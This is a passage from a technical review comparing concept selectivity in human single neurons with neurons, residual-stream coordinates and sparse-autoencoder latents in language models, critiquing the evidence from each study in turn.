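In *Semantic encoding during language comprehension at single-cell resolution*, Jamali, Grannan and colleagues (2024) recorded from a part of the left prefrontal cortex that overlaps with the brain's language network. The 13 participants were having surgery to implant deep brain stimulators, rather than treatment for epilepsy. Each heard an average of 459 different words in the sentences they listened to.

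The researchers used word embeddings to sort the words into nine domains, such as food, animals and actions. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a word. The lists are learned from a large collection of text, and words with similar meanings have similar lists. A cell counted as selective if it fired at a significantly different rate for words in one domain than for all other words.

| Electrode type | Cells | Selective cells | Average selectivity index |
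|---|---|---|---|
| Tungsten wires (10 participants) | 133 | 19 (14%) | 0.32 |
| Neuropixels silicon probes (3 participants) | 154 | 29 (19%) | 0.42 |

Of the 19 selective cells recorded with tungsten wires, 16 passed the test for one domain and 3 passed it for two. A cell that passed for food may still respond to other domains. On the selectivity index, a cell that responded to only one domain would score 1 and a cell that responded equally to all of them would score 0, so the average scores are far from perfect selectivity. At a 5% significance level, up to about seven of the 133 cells could pass by chance. The selective cells still carry some information about meaning, because a decoder using them identified the domain of new words 31% of the time, compared with 11% by chance.

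The test could also miss many polysemantic cells. If a cell responded to "carrots", "lizard" and "broom" but to no other food, animal or object, its average firing rate for each of the three domains would barely change, and it would probably count as unselective. The finding that most selective cells responded to one domain is therefore weak evidence about the 114 cells that failed the test.

Selectivity also depended on the sentence. When participants heard the same words in random order, the average index fell from 0.34 to 0.19 in the nine tungsten-wire cells compared, and from 0.39 to 0.29 in the Neuropixels recordings. Cells also distinguished words that sound the same but differ in meaning, such as "sun" and "son". Across the population, firing rates differed more between such words than between different-sounding words from the same domain. It would be wrong to describe such a cell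 as a detector for a particular word, because its response depends on what the word means in the sentence.

### Meaning across many cells

Recordings from the hippocampus during speech suggest much less selectivity. *A vectorial code for semantics in human hippocampus* (Franch, Mickiewicz and colleagues, 2025), a conference abstract, reports that individual cells responded to several unrelated categories of words. The cells' joint activity still reflected meaning, much as the numbers in an embedding do together. Words with more similar meanings generally produced more similar patterns of activity. This was true when similarity was measured with embeddings that take the surrounding words into account, but the relationship reversed with embeddings that give a word the same numbers in every sentence. It also reversed among words with very similar meanings, where closer meanings produced more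 distinct patterns. Franch and colleagues suggest that this extra separation makes such words easier to tell apart when the activity is noisy.

Yan and Hayden, who belong to the same group, describe a larger analysis of 498 hippocampal cells in 15 patients who listened to 47 minutes of podcasts containing 7,346 words. An algorithm sorted the cells' activity into 13 patterns, each with its own set of preferred words. The words were closer in meaning than chance predicts in only one pattern, about as close as chance predicts in eight, and further apart in four. Yan and Hayden also report that single cells tended to prefer unusually dissimilar words.

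They compared the recordings with simulated concept cells, each of which responded to a narrow set of concepts. The real cells responded to a much wider range of words. The similarity between the simulated cells' patterns of activity was almost unrelated to similarity in meaning. This is expected if each cell responds to only one concept, because "dog" and "wolf" then activate different cells, and their patterns are no more alike than those for "dog" and "teapot". But a real cell that responds to both Aniston and Kudrow makes the patterns for these related concepts more similar, so a population of real concept cells might resemble the recordings more closely than the simulated one did.

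Speech can also make cells look less selective than they are. The podcasts averaged 2.6 words per second, or one every 0.38 seconds. In De Falco, Ison and colleagues (2016), *Long-term coding of personal and universal associations underlying the memory web*, cells in the medial temporal lobe took an average of 0.25 seconds to start responding to a picture. If responses to speech take as long, many spikes that follow one word could be responses to the previous one. Averaging over many occurrences of a word reduces this problem, but rare words don't occur often enough for this. *Attention is all you need (in the brain)* proposes that the hippocampus represents context through this mixing, and that its response to a word is a weighted sum of the responses to that word and to the words around it.

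### Mixed selectivity

A cell has mixed selectivity if its firing depends on more than one variable, such as a word and its context. If w is 1 when the word is "bank" and c is 1 when the preceding words are about rivers, a simple model of the firing rate is

r = a + bw + dc + ewc.

If e is 0, context changes the firing rate by the same amount for every word. Otherwise, the cell's preference between words depends on the context, and its mixed selectivity is nonlinear.

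Nonlinear mixing makes some combinations of variables easier to decode. No weighted sum of w and c, even with a constant added, can be 1 when both are present or both are absent and 0 otherwise. With a third cell whose rate is wc, the sum 1 − w − c + 2wc does this. The third cell is a poor detector for the word "bank" because it misses every use of the word that refers to a financial institution. But it may be a perfect detector for riverbanks, so a cell with mixed selectivity for two variables isn't always polysemantic.

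Yan and Hayden compared models in which firing depended on the word alone, on separate effects of word and context, or on their interaction. The interaction model fitted best for nearly every context length. About a quarter of all cells appeared to carry information only under this model.

Results from concept cells suggest the opposite. In *Lack of context modulation in human single neuron responses*, Rey, Panagiotaropoulos and colleagues (2025) had patients learn and recall two stories about the same person or place. Among the cells that responded to that person or place, 97% didn't change their response between stories during learning, and none changed it during recall. Fewer than 1% of the other cells responded to a person or place in only one of the stories. Bausch, Niediek and colleagues (2026), in *Distinct neuronal populations in the human brain combine content and context*, likewise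 conclude that separate groups of cells handle content and context and coordinate their activity.

The two sets of results may be compatible, because they concern different kinds of context. The meaning of "bank" changes with the preceding words, but Jennifer Aniston is the same person in every story. A cell that represents meaning should change its response in the first case but not the second. The podcast analysis also included every recorded cell, whereas the 97% figure covers only cells that had already shown a clear response.

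### Whether concepts that share a cell occur together

Opposite directions of one dimension can represent two concepts with little error only if the concepts rarely occur together. De Falco and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on whether this holds in the brain. They examined 261 units, recorded from 49 patients, that each responded to at least two of about 100 pictures, mostly of people and places. For each pair of pictures, they divided the number of web pages that mentioned both subjects by a number based on how often each appeared alone. They meant this score to measure association, but it also measures co-occurrence.

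Pairs of pictures that activated the same unit had higher association scores than pairs in which only one picture activated it. This also held in a smaller test with 19 single units, in which patients rated how strongly they associated the pictures. Visual similarity and familiarity didn't explain the result, and neither did broad categories. When a cell responded to two actors, for example, those two tended to be more closely associated than other pairs of actors. The cells also responded too quickly for the second picture to have merely reminded the patient of the first.

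So concepts that share a cell occur together more often than chance predicts, not less often, as exclusivity would require. But the effect is limited. A cell that responded to one picture had about a 4% chance of responding to a strongly associated one and about a 1% chance of responding to a weakly associated one. Weakly associated pairs are far more common. If 5% of pairs were strongly associated and the rest weakly, only 0.05 × 4% / (0.05 × 4% + 0.95 × 1%) = 17% of the pairs that share a cell would be strongly associated. Most of a cell's concepts could therefore be nearly unrelated to one another.

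Evidence also suggests that seeing two things together can make a cell that responds to one respond to both. Arruda and Quian Quiroga describe an experiment by Ison and colleagues in which patients learned pairs of pictures. Cells that had responded to only one picture in a pair began to respond to the other as well. In about half of the cases, the cell responded to the new picture as quickly as to the original, so it was probably not just reacting to a memory of the original. *Two kinds of memory signals in neurons of the human hippocampus* (Urgolites, Wixted and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of an Eiffel Tower cell that starts responding to Jackie Chan after the two appear together.

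This doesn't refute the theory, because training rewarded the toy networks only for recovering each feature. A memory system also has to use one thing as a cue to recall another, and a cell that responds to both a friend and the café where you met could help with that. But the cell's response alone doesn't distinguish seeing the friend from seeing the café.

Some researchers think that the hippocampus must keep new memories from overwriting old ones. In the models that Urgolites and colleagues tested, it does this by having each event activate a small and largely separate group of cells. They recorded from patients who saw a series of words, each shown twice. The strongest 0.25% of responses to repeated words came from 112 hippocampal cells, which responded strongly to an average of only 1.66 of the roughly 188 words each was tested on.

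That average is weaker evidence than it seems, because the researchers fixed the number of strong responses in advance. Only 186 responses passed the cutoff, and 186 divided by 112 is 1.66. Scattering those responses at random over all 396 recorded cells would have given a lower average, about 1.25. The better evidence is that the hippocampus had more extreme responses to repeated words than to new ones. Tallman, Steinmetz and Wixted (2025), in *Neuronal allocation and sparse coding of episodic memories in the human hippocampus*, looked for the same effect in another group's recordings. In the hippocampus, the difference between old and new pictures was in the expected direction but not statistically significant (p = 0.07), although it was significantly larger than in the amygdala (p = 0.049).

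Yan and Hayden suggest that cells can respond to many unrelated words at little risk because the concepts in language rarely occur together, and they compare this with superposition in language models. Their evidence is that a cell's preferred words are often further apart in meaning than chance predicts. However, distance in meaning doesn't measure how rarely words occur together. "Airplane" and "Leslie Nielsen" mean very different things but occur together in reviews of the film, and "sofa" and "couch" mean the same thing but seldom appear in the same sentence.

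The two studies could therefore both be right, because a cell's concepts could come from distant categories and still be associated through events, as in the airplane cell. Their results could also differ because one study used pictures of familiar people and places and the other used ordinary nouns in continuous speech. To test whether a cell's concepts rarely occur together, researchers could count how often each cell's preferred words in the podcast study appear in the same sentence in a large collection of text, and compare the counts with those for random words of the same frequency.

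## Language models: neurons and residual-stream coordinates

Studies of single dimensions in language models have mostly tested either MLP neurons, which each apply a nonlinear function, or coordinates of the residual stream, which don't. This difference is a reason to expect neurons to line up with concepts more than coordinates do, so a finding about one may not hold for the other.

### The first surveys of neurons

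The neuron that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text comes from a one-layer transformer with only 512 MLP neurons, which Bricken and colleagues trained on 100 billion tokens from the Pile. A model this small has to predict many kinds of text with few neurons, so we would expect some neurons to serve several purposes. The example shows that polysemantic neurons exist in language models, but not how common they are in larger ones.

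In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) surveyed a larger model, GPT-2 XL. They had GPT-4 write a short explanation for each of its roughly 307,000 MLP neurons, then used the explanation alone to predict the neuron's values. The explanations captured over half of the variance for only 5,203 neurons, or 1.7%.

A neuron among the other 98% may still respond to a single concept, but one that GPT-4 failed to recognise or that is hard to put into a few words. Conversely, an explanation that lists two unrelated things can predict a polysemantic neuron's activity well. The survey is therefore better evidence that neurons are hard to describe briefly than that they respond to several concepts.

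### Neurons for contexts

In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) started from concepts and looked for neurons that detect them. They trained sparse probes, which are classifiers that predict a property of a text from the values of at most k neurons. With k = 1, a probe shows how well a single neuron separates texts with the property from texts without it. They tested over 100 properties in seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

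Some neurons came close to detecting a single context. One was active on French text, another on code in the programming language Go and a third on documents from the US Patent Office, and each was almost inactive elsewhere. The probes used a neuron's average over a whole text, which can't distinguish a neuron that responds to French from one that responds only to French nouns, so the researchers also recorded the neurons' values on every token. The Go neuron was active on the keyword "return" in Go code but not on the same keyword in other programming languages.

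They then set single neurons to zero and measured the change in the model's loss, which reflects how badly it predicts the next token. Removing one neuron raised the loss on French text by an average of 8% in the smallest model, which has about 12,000 neurons, but by only 0.2% in the largest, which has about 524,000. Removing a context neuron barely changed the loss on text from other contexts. The smaller effect in the larger model doesn't show that its neuron is less selective, because other neurons may carry the same information.

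Gurnee and colleagues think these neurons are monosemantic but say this is extremely difficult to prove. The French neuron also responded to French names in other languages, and many code neurons were inactive in comments. A neuron could also respond to something so rare that a random sample of text would miss it.

One of their own examples shows how much the sample matters. A neuron for the titles of scientific papers had an F1 score above 0.95, yet by raw count less than half of its activations were on those titles. The rest were on section titles, which made up so little of the text outside paper titles that they hardly affected the score. The precision of the monarch butterfly unit in AlexNet depended on the sample in the same way.

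Some neurons respond to categories that don't match those in grammar books. In the largest model, one neuron was active on every passive verb but also on neighbouring prepositions. Another was active on most verbs but not on passive ones. In a probe for "verb", the second neuron would have high precision and low recall, although it may accurately detect a narrower category.

### Neurons for word sequences

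Gurnee and colleagues found much less selectivity when they looked for compound words. They took 21 pairs of words that mean something different together than apart, such as "social security" and "prime factors", and searched for neurons that were active on the pair but not on either word in other combinations. For each pair they found many neurons that made this distinction almost perfectly. But on a much larger collection of text, the same neurons also responded to a huge variety of unrelated word sequences.

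The top-activating examples for one of these neurons also depended heavily on the corpus. In 300 million tokens, the neuron responded to "prime factors" and many other sequences. In a different sample of 10 billion tokens, 16 of its top 20 examples were the same fragment of German words beginning with "Schönhe", so someone who read only that list might have called it a detector for those words.

A network can still recognise "social security" by combining several such neurons. Gurnee and colleagues added the values of three neurons from the same layer, and the sum separated the pair almost perfectly from all other combinations they observed. This works because few other word pairs activate all three neurons. If each neuron responded to an independently chosen 1% of all word pairs, all three would respond to only one pair in a million.

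This arrangement depends on exactly one pair of tokens ending at each position, so that two pairs sharing a neuron can never both be present at the same token. If two pairs could occur together, each might activate some of the three neurons, and the combination could be mistaken for "social security". The concepts that share a neuron exclude each other only at a single token, so "social security" and "prime factors" can still appear in the same document, or even the same sentence.

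This is weak evidence that training makes concepts share a neuron because they are exclusive, since any two word pairs are exclusive in this sense and would have passed the test. Better evidence comes from comparing word pairs with contexts. A French text contains thousands of different French word sequences, so a neuron for French has to be active alongside the neurons for all of them. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that contexts get their own neurons partly because they are not always exclusive and partly because they matter so much for prediction, but they don't separate these two reasons.

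Word-sequence neurons were common in early layers and context neurons in middle ones. In the toy networks, features that shared dimensions had large input weights and negative constants, which removed small amounts of cross-talk. The first quarter of layers in the Pythia models had the same combination. This is indirect evidence that these layers use more superposition than later ones, since the combination could have other causes.

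Gurnee and colleagues found neurons for particular kinds of athlete, and only one was active for each athlete's name. This was probably because each athlete in the dataset had one sport. On ordinary text, most of these neurons responded to anything about their sport, and the one for hockey responded to Canada, so a report on the Olympics could activate several. Gurnee and colleagues also found neurons for a person's gender and for whether the person is alive. Accurate detectors for "woman", "living" and "footballer" must all be active on the name of a living female footballer.

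### Groups of neurons

If a single neuron doesn't identify a concept, a small group may do so. Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025), in *Decomposing MLP Activations into Interpretable Features via Semi-Nonnegative Matrix Factorization*, looked for groups of neurons that are active together. They recorded the neurons of one MLP layer on many tokens and arranged the values in a matrix A, with a row for each neuron and a column for each token. They then approximated this matrix as a product:

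A ≈ ZY.

Each column of Z is a feature, a weighted combination of a small share of the neurons. Each row of Y gives that feature's strength on every token. The strengths can't be negative, so the method can rebuild each token's activations only by adding features.

In GPT-2 small, the method found a feature for each day of the week. All seven shared a core set of neurons, and each also had some of its own. The Saturday and Sunday features shared more neurons with each other than with the weekday features. Randomly chosen features overlapped little with any of the seven.

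Shafran and colleagues tested what these neurons do by giving GPT-2 large the prompt "I think that" and amplifying one group of neurons at a time. They measured the change in each day's logit, the score that the model converts into a probability for the next token. Amplifying the core neurons raised all seven logits by 4.7 to 6.0. Amplifying the neurons specific to one day raised that day's logit by 0.5 to 4.5 and lowered the other days' logits in 40 of 42 cases. The exceptions were Thursday's neurons, which raised Wednesday's logit by 0.6, and Saturday's neurons, which raised Sunday's by 0.7.

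A core neuron may detect the single concept "day of the week", even though it could look polysemantic to someone who tested it against seven separate labels. The day-specific neurons are harder to judge because they are specific only in comparison with the other six days, and any of them could also respond to something unrelated to the calendar. Only one token can come next, so a neuron that predicts Thursday is more useful if it also makes the alternatives less likely. These opposing effects are not evidence that days rarely occur together in text, where phrases such as "Monday to Friday" are common.

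The sets of neurons that Arora and colleagues found for subject-verb agreement show how few neurons one task may need. For each sentence, such as "The secretaries near the cars have", the researchers calculated m, the logit of the correct verb form minus the logit of the incorrect one. The faithfulness of a set of neurons C is

(m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅)),

where m(M) is the result for the intact model, m(C) is the result when every neuron outside the set keeps its average value, and m(∅) is the result when all neurons do. A set with a faithfulness of 1 is enough to reproduce the model's preference for the correct verb.

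In Llama 3.1 8B, about 200 neurons gave a faithfulness close to 1. Holding only those neurons at their average values removed nearly all of the preference. The same neuron at two positions in a sentence was counted twice, so there may be fewer distinct neurons. With the best method for ranking neurons, the sets of neurons were about as small as sets of sparse autoencoder latents.

They also studied 50 questions that require two steps, such as naming the capital of the state that contains Dallas. For the Dallas question, their method found 257 important neurons. They picked out 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, including "Texas" and "say a capital". Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name a different state's capital. Changing any other group except "state" also altered the model's top answer in a way that matched the group's label.

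Changing a single neuron could also have a large effect. One neuron in the "say a capital" group was described as "the phrase 'is' when referring to state capitals". Scaling its value to somewhere between zero and twice the original could change the model's top answer from the capital to the state in most of the 50 questions.

These results show that a few neurons can control a task, but a neuron that is important for one task can still respond to many other things, and the neurons' descriptions suggest that some do. In the "Dallas" group, one neuron responded mainly to Houston, and in the "say Austin" group, one responded to words ending in "un". Such neurons can contribute to the right answer without detecting Dallas or Austin. The groups also include only 23 of the 257 neurons, and the researchers chose those 23 partly because their descriptions made sense.

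### Coordinates in the middle of BERT

Evidence that residual-stream coordinates match single concepts is harder to find, but one study of BERT reports some. In *Metric-Learning Encoding Models Identify Processing Profiles of Linguistic Features in BERT's Representations*, Jalouzot, Sobczyk and colleagues (2024) examined BERT's 768 coordinates in every layer. Bolukbasi and colleagues had examined the same coordinates, mainly in the last layer, and found them no easier to interpret than random directions.

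Jalouzot and colleagues generated 522 very short sentences that varied in nine properties, such as tense. For each coordinate, they predicted the squared difference d² between its values on two sentences:

d² ≈ Σ wₖΔₖ,

where Δₖ is 1 if the sentences differ in property k and 0 otherwise, and no weight wₖ can be negative. "He smiles" and "He smiled" differ only in tense, so the predicted d² for this pair is the weight for tense. They then estimated how much each property contributed to the predictions and grouped coordinates with similar profiles.

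In layer 5, four of the five groups each had one dominant property, roughly ten times as important as any other. The properties were whether the sentence is a question, the type of subject (such as a pronoun or a noun), whether the subject is animate, and tense. The fifth group was a mixture. From layer 6 onwards, only a group for questions and a mixed group remained. The two BERT studies may both be right, because they concentrated on different layers.

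However, a coordinate's "dominant" property is dominant only among nine properties in sentences of two or three words, so a coordinate that follows tense in this dataset may respond to many other things in ordinary text. The researchers also divided each coordinate's profile by the accuracy of its predictions, so a coordinate that follows tense only weakly can look as specialised as one that follows it closely. They didn't repeat the analysis on rotated coordinates, which would have shown whether BERT's own axes are special.

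Models of a whole layer also predicted the distances between sentences better than models of single coordinates. The best fit in each layer used between 10 and 100 coordinates. Some grammatical information is therefore spread across coordinates, even where some of them are selective.

The properties that the selective coordinates represent can also occur together. For example, "Who smiled?" is a question in the past tense, so it affects the coordinates for both properties. These coordinates are disentangled, like separate dimensions for an object's size and colour.

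### Outlier dimensions

Researchers call residual-stream coordinates with extreme values "outlier dimensions", whatever the coordinates represent. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah linked some outlier dimensions to the training algorithm.

A coordinate's large value is not evidence that it is selective for a concept. Suppose one coordinate is always 50, while the other 1,279 vary independently around 0 with a standard deviation of 1. The large coordinate contributes 2,500 to each token's squared activation norm, and the others together contribute about 1,279. Two unrelated tokens therefore have a cosine similarity of about 2,500/3,779, or 0.66, because of a coordinate that is the same for both. That coordinate would have perfect recall as a detector for French, but its precision would only equal the share of tokens that are French.

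An outlier dimension could still carry information if its value changed with the input. To test this, one would have to compare its values on text with and without a concept, as for any other coordinate. The experiments with rotated streams suggest only that a model can work without outlier dimensions.

### Sign patterns over many coordinates

*Bag of Dims* (Nalagatla, 2026) claims that a language model's own coordinates are already a good basis for reading concepts. According to the paper, the sign of each coordinate encodes content and its size encodes confidence. On this view, a concept is a set of coordinates with a typical pattern of signs, and it can be detected by counting how many signs match.

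Nalagatla ran every token in the vocabulary through four language models, one token at a time. The paper defines 175 categories, such as animals and emotions, with 50 example tokens each. If a coordinate is positive for a share p of a category's tokens and a share q of the whole vocabulary, its score is

(1 + |p − q|)/2.

The paper calls this score the AUC, and it also equals the coordinate's balanced accuracy when the threshold is zero. The best coordinate for each category scored between 0.77 and 0.84 on average, depending on the model. For random sets of 50 tokens, the best coordinate scored below 0.70 in 99% of cases, so picking the best of thousands of coordinates does not by itself explain the result.

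A coordinate with a score of 0.80 is still far from being a detector. It could be positive for 80% of animal words and 20% of other tokens. If 500 of 250,000 tokens were animal words, it would be positive for 400 of them and for 49,900 other tokens, a precision of 0.8%.

Counting signs across many coordinates worked much better, with an AUC between 0.975 and 0.993, this time calculated from pairs of tokens as for PRISM's descriptions. In running text, the sign patterns scored between 0.72 and 0.86 in the three models tested. The patterns also reflected some effects of context. Nalagatla compared sentences that used the same word in different senses, such as "train" as a vehicle and as a verb. In three of the four models, the word matched the category's pattern better in the appropriate sentence 77–80% of the time. In the fourth, Qwen3-32B, the result was close to chance.

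This is better evidence for a distributed code than for single-dimension detectors. In another experiment, Nalagatla found 1,500 sign patterns without using labels. In Qwen 3.5-4B, a typical pattern covered about 897 of the 2,560 coordinates (35%), so an average coordinate belonged to about 525 patterns. Two patterns shared about 35% of their coordinates, as we would expect from random sets of that size. Concepts therefore don't seem to have separate sets of coordinates.

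Nalagatla's interventions also point to a distributed code. Reversing the signs of a category's coordinates near the end of the model lowered the average logit of the category's words by 5 to 24 in 18 of 20 tests. Reversing the same number of random coordinates lowered it by at most 4.3. But reversing only some of the category's coordinates had little effect until about 200 to 500 were reversed. If the model relied on single coordinates as detectors, reversing a few of the best ones should have had a noticeable effect.

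The paper also doesn't report a comparison with rotated coordinates, which it needs to support its claim that the model's own coordinates are a suitable basis. A simple calculation suggests the method would also work after a rotation. Suppose tokens' activations vary independently and equally in all 2,560 coordinates, and a category shifts its tokens' activations by a quarter of the typical length of this variation. A random rotation spreads the shift over nearly all coordinates. In about 800 of them, the category's tokens then have its typical sign at least 60% of the time, compared with 50% for other tokens. Across those 800 coordinates, a token from the category matches about 520 signs on average and any other token matches about 400, with a standard deviation of about 14. Counting matching signs would therefore separate the two groups almost perfectly, even though no coordinate has any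 special meaning.

Several of Nalagatla's other results have the same limitation. A trained linear classifier gave coordinates weights whose signs matched the category's pattern in 99.9% of cases, and a small nonlinear network did no better. This suggests that a linear combination is enough, but a linear combination of hundreds of coordinates is a direction, and one would still be enough after a rotation. Randomly initialised models scored only 0.60 to 0.68 for the best coordinate, which shows that training creates the structure but not whether the structure lines up with the axes.

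Nalagatla also reports that the signs of different coordinates are nearly independent. Their mutual information averaged about 0.005 bits or less, out of a maximum of 1 bit. However, two coordinates can respond to the same rare concept and still appear independent by this measure. If each is positive for 80% of animal words and 20% of other tokens, and animal words make up 0.2% of the vocabulary, their shared response to animals adds only about 0.00001 bits. Low mutual information between coordinates doesn't rule out overlapping feature directions either. In one of Nalagatla's own toy networks, 22 features shared 20 dimensions, and the mutual information was also 0.005 bits.

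Finally, Nalagatla argues that groups of MLP neurons write the sign patterns into the residual stream. In Qwen 3.5-4B, the 200 neurons whose output weights best matched a pattern reproduced 79% of its signs by majority vote. But even if the weights were random and independent, the best 200 of 9,216 neurons would be expected to reproduce about 87% of the signs in a pattern of 897 coordinates. The majority vote is therefore no evidence that these neurons work together to write the pattern.

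### Language models, image networks and human neurons

Balanced accuracy allows a rough comparison between language models and image networks. The table compares the butterfly and airplane units with Nalagatla's results for language models and two image transformers, DINOv2 and ViT-Base. DINOv2 learned from unlabeled images, while ViT-Base learned to classify images.

| Network | Dimension | Concepts | Balanced accuracy |
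|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | One chosen unit | Monarch butterflies | 91% |
| VGG-16 | One chosen unit | Airplanes | 86% |
| DINOv2 | Best residual coordinate for each concept | 12 image categories | 73% on average |
| ViT-Base | Best residual coordinate for each concept | 12 image categories | 76% on average |
| Four language models | Best residual coordinate for each concept | 175 word categories | 77–84% on average |
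| The same language models | Best MLP neuron for each concept | 171–175 word categories | 79–86% on average |

The older image networks score highest, but the comparison favours them because their figures come from single units that researchers had picked out as good examples, with a threshold chosen to suit each unit. The other figures are averages over many concepts, with the threshold fixed at zero. A neuron that is usually close to zero and rises sharply for one concept could score poorly with that threshold, because the sign of its activation doesn't reflect the size of the rise.

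Among the transformers, language models score slightly higher than image models, but this difference is also hard to interpret. The image models have only 768 coordinates, and their categories include broad ones such as food and one with only 11 images. If 768 independent coordinates were each positive half the time, there would be about an even chance that at least one had the same sign on all 11 images, which would score 0.75. The figures therefore don't show that language models have less selective dimensions than image networks.

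The neurons in the last row score only slightly higher than the residual coordinates of the same models. Nalagatla tested both on the same categories, so this comparison is closer than the others. But each model has several times as many neurons as coordinates, so its best neuron has a better chance of a high score. Neurons seem to have little advantage when only the sign of their values is used. Arora and colleagues found a large advantage for neurons over the outputs of the same layer, but they measured how few dimensions a task needs and used the neurons' full values.

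Rotations would be a fairer test, since they compare a network's own axes with other axes in the same space. The network's own axes stood out in AlexNet but not in BERT's last layer. However, the two experiments used different measures and different kinds of dimension. A matched comparison would rotate the MLP neurons of a language model and test them against labelled text the way Zhou and colleagues tested AlexNet.

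No matched comparison with human neurons seems to exist either. Recordings from patients show which of about 100 pictures or several thousand words activate a cell, but not its precision and recall across everything the person encounters. Testing a language model's neuron on 100 unrelated pairs of words would leave the same gap, even if the neuron responded to only one pair. Researchers could give a language model the same podcasts that Yan and Hayden's patients heard and apply the same statistical tests to its neurons. They would need to add noise to the model's activations, since a human cell's response varies when the patient hears the same word twice.

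The evidence on whether concepts that share a dimension occur together is also hard to compare. De Falco and colleagues found that concepts that share a cell tend to be mentioned on the same web pages, whereas word sequences in the Pythia models are mutually exclusive only at single positions in a text. Two word sequences that share a neuron might also appear on the same web pages more often than chance, which Gurnee and colleagues did not test.

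### Why language models might differ

If neurons in language models are less selective than units in image networks, the number of rare features could be one reason. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 2.5 billion pairs of tokens. Most never occur, but the common ones still far outnumber the neurons in a layer. Bricken and colleagues give an argument for why a network would then prefer polysemantic neurons. Suppose N features are equally common and mutually exclusive, and each one predicts a different next token. A single neuron is on for k of them and off for the rest. The lowest possible loss is

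(k/N) ln k + ((N − k)/N) ln(N − k).

With four features, the loss is 0.82 if the neuron responds to one of them and 0.69 if it responds to two. Training therefore favours the polysemantic neuron, even though a single neuron can't have overlapping directions. The advantage grows with the number of features. With 1,000 features, responding to one reduces the loss by only 0.008, while responding to 500 reduces it by 0.69. Ten neurons that each respond to a different half of the features could distinguish all 1,000, but only because the features never occur together.

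This can't fully explain a difference between language models and image networks, because image classifiers usually train with the same kind of loss and their labels are also mutually exclusive. Image classifiers have far fewer possible outputs, with 1,000 classes in ImageNet. But photographs also contain many rare combinations of shapes and textures, and researchers have no agreed way to count the features in text or photographs.

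Co-occurrence is a more promising explanation for differences within a language model. Different word sequences never occur at the same token, and they share neurons, while contexts such as French text occur alongside many other features and often have their own neurons. Both kinds of neuron come from the same models and training data, so differences in model or data can't explain the contrast. Frequency still could, because a single French document gives a French neuron hundreds of tokens on which to be useful, while most word pairs are rare. Researchers could separate the effects of co-occurrence and frequency by comparing contexts with word sequences that are equally frequent and equally useful for prediction.

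It is less clear that co-occurrence explains a difference between text and images. A photograph often shows several objects at once, which should make sharing units a disadvantage. But a convolutional unit responds to one region at a time, and two objects rarely fill the same region. A paragraph can likewise cover several topics, although only one word sequence ends at each token. Whether images or text contain more co-occurring features therefore depends on the size of the region or passage that a dimension responds to.

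Architecture could matter too. AlexNet's convolutional units pass through ReLU, so they can't be negative. In Llama and many other recent models, a neuron's value is the product of two numbers, one of which has passed through a nonlinear function, and the product can be positive or negative. Two mutually exclusive concepts can therefore use opposite signs of the same neuron, which ReLU rules out. Arora and colleagues suggest that this design may also let a layer store more features while keeping few neurons active. Changing the activation function can affect how specific neurons are, but most comparisons between image and language networks vary the architecture, the data and the objective at once. Nalagatla's transformers for images, sound and text have more similar architectures, and all contain coordinates that carry some information about a category. A clearer test would train one architecture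 on images and on text, match the concepts for frequency, and measure precision and recall for single neurons in both.

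## Learned dictionaries: whether the recovered features exclude one another

Few of the neurons and coordinates discussed so far detect one concept with both high precision and high recall. The latents of a sparse autoencoder, whose decoder directions researchers often call a dictionary, may do better, because training pushes the autoencoder to rebuild each activation from a few active latents. But even latents that each detect one concept may not exclude one another, and the training objective can make latents appear to co-occur less often than the concepts they represent.

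### Latents compared with raw coordinates

Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, rated latents with the method Bills and colleagues had used on GPT-2 XL's neurons. It scores each latent by the correlation between the values predicted from its description and its actual values. In the early layers of a small Pythia model, latents scored far higher than the residual stream's own coordinates, random directions, and directions from two standard statistical methods, PCA and ICA. By layer 4, latents scored about the same as ICA directions, and in the final layer they had almost no advantage.

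Many descriptions were also poor. The paper lists five latents from one layer in arbitrary order, and their scores range from −0.11 to 0.57 and average 0.31. The highest-scoring latent, for the number 5, was also weakly active on personal names, so a relatively good score doesn't guarantee that a latent is monosemantic.

Templeton and colleagues had Claude 3 Opus, another Anthropic model, rate how well each latent's description matched text that activated it, from 0 for an irrelevant description to 3 for one that cleanly identified the text. These ratings measure precision but not recall, because they leave out texts that contain the concept but don't activate the latent.

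Researchers can use labelled text to compare latents and coordinates without relying on descriptions of them. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation* (Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues, 2026) lists the 80 units in Gemma 2 2B with the highest average values for each of four parts of speech. Of the residual coordinates on at least one list, about 38% were on all four, compared with about 18% of the latents from a dictionary of about 16,000. However, a unit with a large value on every input would appear on all four lists whatever it represents. Outlier dimensions may therefore inflate the first figure, and latents that are active on most tokens may inflate the second.

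Their other measure compares the distributions of a unit's values for different classes. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. On news articles about four topics, the average was 0.37 for coordinates and 0.65 for latents, and latents also scored higher on the other four datasets. But a unit automatically scores 1 if all its activations fall in one class. A latent active on only two articles would do this by chance a quarter of the time if the topics were equally common. Some of the improvement may therefore reflect how rarely latents are active.

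Interventions give better evidence. Fereidouni and colleagues removed a class more precisely with latents than with coordinates in 38 of 40 comparisons when they weakened only the values typical of that class, but in only 19 of 40 when they set whole units to zero. Many of the strongest latents for a class probably still respond to other classes, since setting them to zero should otherwise have been precise too.

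### Random controls

Random directions in BERT produced readable patterns as often as its own coordinates did, so ratings of latents also need a random control. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B while keeping some of the autoencoders' weights at or near random values. As noted earlier, directions kept near their random starting values scored almost as well as fully trained ones.

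In the version that came closest to normal training, each decoder direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. A language model given descriptions of these latents correctly judged whether texts would activate them 87% of the time, compared with 90% for fully trained latents. The best single latent for a labelled concept, such as the language of a text, predicted that concept with 69% accuracy, compared with 72% for the best fully trained latent.

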